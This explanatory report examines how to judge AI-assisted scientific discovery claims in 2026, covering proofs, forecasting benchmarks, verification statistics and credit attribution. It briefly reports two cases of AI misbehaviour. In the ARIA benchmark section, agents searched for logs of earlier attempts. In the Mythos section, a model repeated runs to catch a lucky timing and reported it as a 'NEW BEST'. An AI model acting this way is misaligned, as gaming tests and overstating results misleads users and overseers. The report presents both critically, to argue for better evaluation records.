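On 25 November 2026, the theoretical physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity, the theory that would combine gravity with quantum mechanics. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that he worked extensively with GPT-6 Astra and that OpenAI provided the computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the perseverance behind the preprint, but the critic Peter Woit called it a "publicity stunt".

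The table shows where each claim stood in late November 2026.

| Claim | True? | New? | Important? | Understood? | Who or what produced it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers to ten Erdős problems | Yes, in published papers | No | Useful as a search | Yes | People wrote the proofs, GPT-5 found them |
| Unit distance disproof | Yes, mathematicians checked it | Yes | Yes | Yes, and people simplified it | An OpenAI model, on a problem people chose |
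| Navier–Stokes with a force | Lean accepted it | Yes, building on earlier human work | Yes, but the unforced case matters more to many | Very little | About 10,000 agents, with staff directing them |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean accepted it | Probably, but a rival draft exists | Yes | Not yet | Levent Alpöge and Claude |
| Matrix exponent of 2.25 | Yes, others proved it again | Yes | In theory, with no practical use yet | Yes | An OpenAI model, on a known problem |
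| AlphaFold 2's protein shapes | Mostly, in blind tests | Yes, for proteins nobody had measured | Yes | The shapes, but not how proteins fold | AlphaFold, trained on biologists' measurements |
| GNoME's crystals | 736 matched real crystals, most are untested | Disputed | Little evidence so far | Partly | GNoME and standard energy calculations |
| The A-Lab's compounds | The team confirmed 36 of 57 | Mostly not new to science | More as automation than as chemistry | Partly | Robots, on targets people chose |
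| The ART enzyme system | The repeats and short RNAs are real | Disputed | Unknown | No | Claude found it, people did the experiments |
| The AI Scientist's workshop paper | Probably, with some errors | Probably | Hardly | Partly | The AI Scientist, with people choosing the papers |
| Quantum gravity preprint | Untested | Apparently | Only if it is true | Disputed | Chandrasekaran and GPT-6 Astra |

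### Where the cases agree and differ

In every row, people chose the problem or at least the subject. ART comes closest to an exception, because an agent found a pattern nobody had told it to look for.

Only two claims have good answers to the first four questions without a serious qualification: the unit distance disproof and the matrix exponent. Both are in mathematics, where checking a proof takes less work than running a laboratory. Checking settled whether the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs were correct so quickly that the main thing missing now is an understanding of them. Chemists and biologists are still arguing about whether some AI claims in their fields are true.

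How easily a claim can be checked depends on the kind of claim. Anyone can confirm ART's repeats by reading public DNA sequences, which is easier than checking most proofs. Testing whether the enzyme edits genes requires a laboratory. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the kinds of check available, with proof checkers such as Lean first, followed by running code and physical experiments. Human judgement and a language model's opinion are near the bottom.

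Easy checks can't show whether a result is new. Lean accepts any valid proof, old or new, and X-ray analysis can't show whether anyone has made a compound before. Doubts about novelty usually arose because a specialist knew of earlier work, published or not.

Physics adds another difficulty because a theory can be mathematically perfect and still describe a universe that isn't ours, as a theoretical physicist explains in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026). Einstein's general relativity first explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. It then predicted how much the Sun should bend starlight, and astronomers tested that prediction during an eclipse in 1919. Chandrasekaran's preprint reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes and recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. A theory of quantum gravity must do both, but these results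 only agree with what physicists already accepted. Other candidate theories exist, and no experiment has yet shown which, if any, is correct.

### Seven methods and their blind spots

Evaluators have several ways to test a claim, and each leaves something out.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective test | Leaked answers, and explanations invented afterwards | Whether the result matters |
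| Training cut-off | Answers the model remembers | Hints in the question, and later text in the training data |
| Literature search by specialists | Old results in new words | Unpublished work and passing remarks |
| Independent replication | Luck and faulty measurements | Mistakes that both groups make, and lack of novelty |
| Published prompts and logs | Steering, copying and discarded results | Leaks through training |
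| Records of human contribution | Ideas and choices that came from people | Hints that nobody wrote down |
| Full denominators | A few lucky successes among many failures | Whether the successes are important |

Developers often leave out the evidence these methods need. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems, most of them in computing, where sharing such evidence is easy. Of these, 83% had released code, but code alone often doesn't show how a system reached a particular result. Only 38% had released either the random starting values needed to repeat a run or a log of its steps, and only 38% reported any check for novelty. The sample is small, and the people classifying the systems agreed less about novelty checks than about released files.

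Some older systems kept better records. Adam, a robot built to study yeast genes, recorded its hypotheses and where each came from in a form computers could read. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls it the first machine to make new scientific discoveries through its own cycle of hypotheses and experiments. King led the work on Adam, so he isn't a neutral judge of that claim, but others can inspect the records. He wants new systems to keep complete records too.

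### General relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a cut-off test at an AI conference in New Delhi, according to *El test de Einstein* (El País, 2026). Developers would train a model on everything people knew up to 1911, then see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis predicts that an AI system will pass within a decade.

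A pass would be easy to recognise. In general relativity, matter curves space and time, and the curvature determines how matter moves. The model's theory should account for the extra turn of about 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, without anyone adjusting the theory to fit. It should also predict that starlight passing near the Sun bends twice as much as Newton's physics suggests.

The test is still retrospective, because the examiners know the answer. It also gives the model a head start, because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which was the starting point for general relativity. Asking the model about gravity would also reveal that there is a better theory to find, which Einstein could not be sure of.

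The hardest part may be the training data. Michael Hla tried a similar experiment with a small model of 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that he trained it on about 22 billion tokens written before 1900. It failed to discover relativity or quantum physics, according to Monitor.hr's *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*. This is weak evidence about AI in general, because today's leading models learn from trillions of tokens. There may not be enough old writing to train a model of that quality, so a failure could be due to a lack of data. Modern knowledge could also leak into the training data and explain a success, since scans of old books can have wrong dates or modern introductions.

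Tom Zahavy, also at Google DeepMind, thinks the obstacle is the models themselves. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models are good at finding patterns in data and are quickly mastering deduction from assumptions, but have no mechanism for inventing an explanation. Einstein had few observations that called for a new theory, so he could not have reached one just by finding patterns in them. If Zahavy is right, more old text would not help. A model that passed the 1911 test would refute him. The mathematical results of late 2026 don't, because a proof starts from agreed assumptions.

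### Forecasting 4,760 scientific results

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, used the training cut-offs of existing models. They turned 4,760 results that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026 in eight areas of science into 17,429 questions. The questions asked whether a result would happen by a certain date, which approach would work, how the model itself would solve the problem and when the result would appear. The scores below cover only results that appeared after each model's training data ended.

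One result concerned the receptor through which morphine relieves pain. By December 2025, researchers had found a compound that strengthened painkillers in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted that this would not happen by then and gave an estimate of November 2029. It also chose the wrong approach from four options.

GPT-5.4 picked the right approach 79.2% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. On yes-or-no questions about whether a result would happen, it scored 49.1% and the best of the six models scored 52.6%, both below the 57% that always answering "no" would have scored.

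GPT-5.4 also struggled when it had no list of approaches to choose from. Judges gave its own proposals 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to the method that worked, but rated them higher for feasibility. A low resemblance score doesn't make a proposal bad, because a different method could also have worked. But the contrast with the 79.2% scored with a list shows how much a list of options helps, and many science benchmarks provide one.

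Wu and colleagues conclude that skill at scientific reasoning does not reliably carry over to forecasting. That seems right for the six models they tested, but none of those is among the newest. The researchers also gave people and GPT-4o the same documents about 100 results in AI research. The people answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly. The researchers told the people to skip any result they recognised, but some may have half-remembered the answers, and GPT-4o was already an old model.

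Another weakness of the yes-or-no questions is that the researchers created those with the answer "no" by altering real results, and it is hard to be certain that nobody achieved the altered versions. More importantly, forecasting is different from discovering. Whether a team publishes by December depends on its money, its equipment and the journal's speed, and a model could have a good idea but be bad at predicting these factors.

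The study also includes some prospective questions, whose answers nobody knew when the models replied. One was when AI agents would reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well they use computer programs. The best score in April 2026 was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted.

### Easier ways to hide the answer

Evaluators can make it harder for a model to recall an answer without having to train a new model. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn famous discoveries into puzzles that avoid the field's technical vocabulary. But the puzzle still gives the model the problem to solve, and a good model may recognise an old idea without its usual name.

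A model can also be tested on unpublished work. OpenAI's model solved 49 of 50 unpublished physics problems, according to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*. The test is still retrospective because the experts already had their own answers, but when some of the model's answers differed from theirs, they checked and found small errors in their own calculations.

*An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five virtual worlds created by ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Each world has about five hidden, invented laws of nature that don't hold on Earth. An AI system called Albert has up to 24 hours to find them by running experiments with simulated instruments. In the chemistry world, Albert found every rule when it used GPT-5.5 but only two when it used Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the ecology, genetics and physics worlds, it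 found no more than three with either model.

This is a good way to separate discovery from memory, because nobody has written about these laws. But in early runs, some agents looked for logs from previous attempts, so the researchers had to isolate each run. The scoring is generous. It counts only the best of three attempts, which raises the scores of unreliable models, just as the pass@4 rule did on CritPt. It also doesn't penalize false rules, though a scientist who announced false laws alongside true ones would cause other people a lot of trouble.

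### How many of the hits are real?

AI systems can propose far more candidates than people can test thoroughly. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, warn that having so many candidates could hold science back unless checking keeps pace.

Suppose a system proposes 10,000 candidate drugs and 1% of them work. A laboratory test finds 90% of those that work but wrongly passes 5% of the others:

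| | Work | Don't work | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Pass one test | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Pass a second independent test | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| Pass a third | 73 | about 1 | 98% |

The test sounds good, but about 85% of the candidates that pass it once are useless, because there were so many useless ones to begin with. In general, if a share p of the candidates are real, and the test passes a share s of the real ones and f of the others, the share of passes that are real is

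ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If half the original candidates had worked, 95% of those that passed a single test would have been real. The same laboratory result is therefore much stronger evidence for a candidate with good independent support than for one from the top of a long list.

The second test helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first test's. Suppose half of the 495 false passes have a flaw that neither test detects. Then about 260 of them pass again, and only 24% of the candidates that pass both tests work. Repeating the A-Lab's X-ray analysis the same way could have this problem, because a disordered crystal may look ordered both times.

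Agreement between AI models can also be less independent than it seems, since models learn from much of the same text. A better approach is to look for a different kind of evidence, as the historian Mark Humphries did in a case IO+ describes. After GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both named the same French aristocrat as the likely author of an unsigned sketchbook from 1808, Humphries compared the handwriting and travel descriptions.

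The same arithmetic shows when the number of failed attempts matters. If a system tries 4,000 problems and Lean accepts a proof of one, the 3,999 failures don't make that proof less likely to be correct, because Lean almost never accepts an incorrect proof. They do help predict how often the system will succeed again. With a less reliable test, the failures also make it more likely that the one success is a false positive.

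### What happened to the early claims about Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic described checking such claims in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In the first weeks of internal use, there were several claims that the model had independently made a major contribution to research. Anthropic followed up each claim, and the contributions appeared to be real but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood".

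In some cases, Mythos had reliably carried out an approach that a person specified. In others, it became less clear who deserved the credit once Anthropic looked at the full timeline. Short announcements usually leave out these details.

Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up only positive claims. Those were the most likely to prove overstated, and the company would have missed any contribution that nobody had noticed. The system card doesn't give the number of claims or describe them. Anthropic was also explaining why it thought the model could not yet automate AI research, and finding that the model had contributed less than first claimed supported that conclusion. Still, the company could interview its staff and examine its records. If its first impressions were wrong, outsiders with less information should expect theirs to be wrong more often.

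Another example in the system card shows why logs are useful. A user asked Mythos to make a program faster. After improving it, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code in the hope of a lucky timing. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a "NEW BEST", although its notes gave a typical time of about 7.58. Anyone who saw only the final number would have missed that the apparent gain of 1.4% was luck.

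### The cost of checking

The strongest objection to these methods is that they are slow. Sky News Arabia describes an experiment in which a researcher asked ChatGPT and Claude to choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a paper together. The models produced a draft within hours, but people needed weeks to check it. If every draft took that long, checking would use up the time AI had saved.

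Evaluators can save work by doing the easiest checks first. A specialist who finds the result in an old paper can save a laboratory months of work, and a modest claim needs fewer checks than a famous one. Some experiments are also getting faster. At Yale, Logan Wright's group lets Claude collect data and control the laser pulses that hit a rubidium atom. The News International reports that one night of this can produce as much as a week of human work. A complete log should be easy to keep because a computer controls every input and output, but few experiments are that easy to automate.

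Publishing everything also has risks, because prompts can reveal a company's methods or a scientist's unfinished ideas. According to the Bengali-language site Bigganchinta, the astrophysicist Janna Levin will not discuss a problem she is working on because she fears that someone could type a few words into a chatbot and publish first. An independent auditor could read the logs privately, but readers would then have to trust the auditor.

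It is reasonable to ask AI developers how many attempts they made in total, even though human scientists rarely publish their failed ideas. A person can try only a few ideas in a year, while a company can run thousands of attempts in a week and announce one. Readers need this information more as the number of attempts grows.

### Can AI be a discoverer?

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can discover anything. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, describe the common view that a discoverer needs certain mental abilities. Versions of this view require skill in the field, awareness of the limits of that skill, or broad knowledge of the subject. In 1974 Chinese farmers digging a well found pieces of the Terracotta Army, but most people credit archaeologists with the discovery because the farmers didn't know what they had found.

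Duede and Friedman reply with the example of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967, as a second-year doctoral student, she noticed a strange regular signal in data from a radio telescope. She needed others' help to understand it, yet she clearly discovered the first pulsar. Duede and Friedman think that a discoverer is whoever reveals or fills a gap in knowledge. An AI system can do that without understanding its result.

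Duede and Friedman's main real example is a system that found a better rule for packing items into as few boxes as possible when the items arrive one at a time. A language model wrote the rules, and a program tested them and returned the best ones to the model to improve. They credit the whole system with the discovery. But people wrote the testing program and left only one function for the model to fill in, so crediting the system doesn't tell us how much of the work people did.

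Another objection is that a person set the goal, so the AI was only a tool. *AI Can't Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans* (2025), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, finds this reasonable for current systems but doubts that it holds in principle. If someone told an AI to "do good physics" and it came up with hypotheses the person had never considered, it would be odd to give that person all the credit.

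Other people object to the question itself. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that AI companies present their systems as discoverers rather than instruments like a microscope. Critics say this doesn't fit how science works, because new knowledge comes from many people and a growing set of tools. RAND's 2025 commentary predicted that it would be hard to say afterwards how much credit a language model deserved, and Anthropic's follow-up on Mythos supports this prediction.

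A list of who did what would tell readers more than the name of one discoverer. For ART, the list would show that Claude found the repeats and the biologists did the laboratory work. Whether Mestre found the system first is a separate question. None of this requires deciding whether Claude understands biology. People will still argue about credit because jobs and prizes depend on it, but Duede and Friedman don't think making a discovery would entitle an AI system to a prize.
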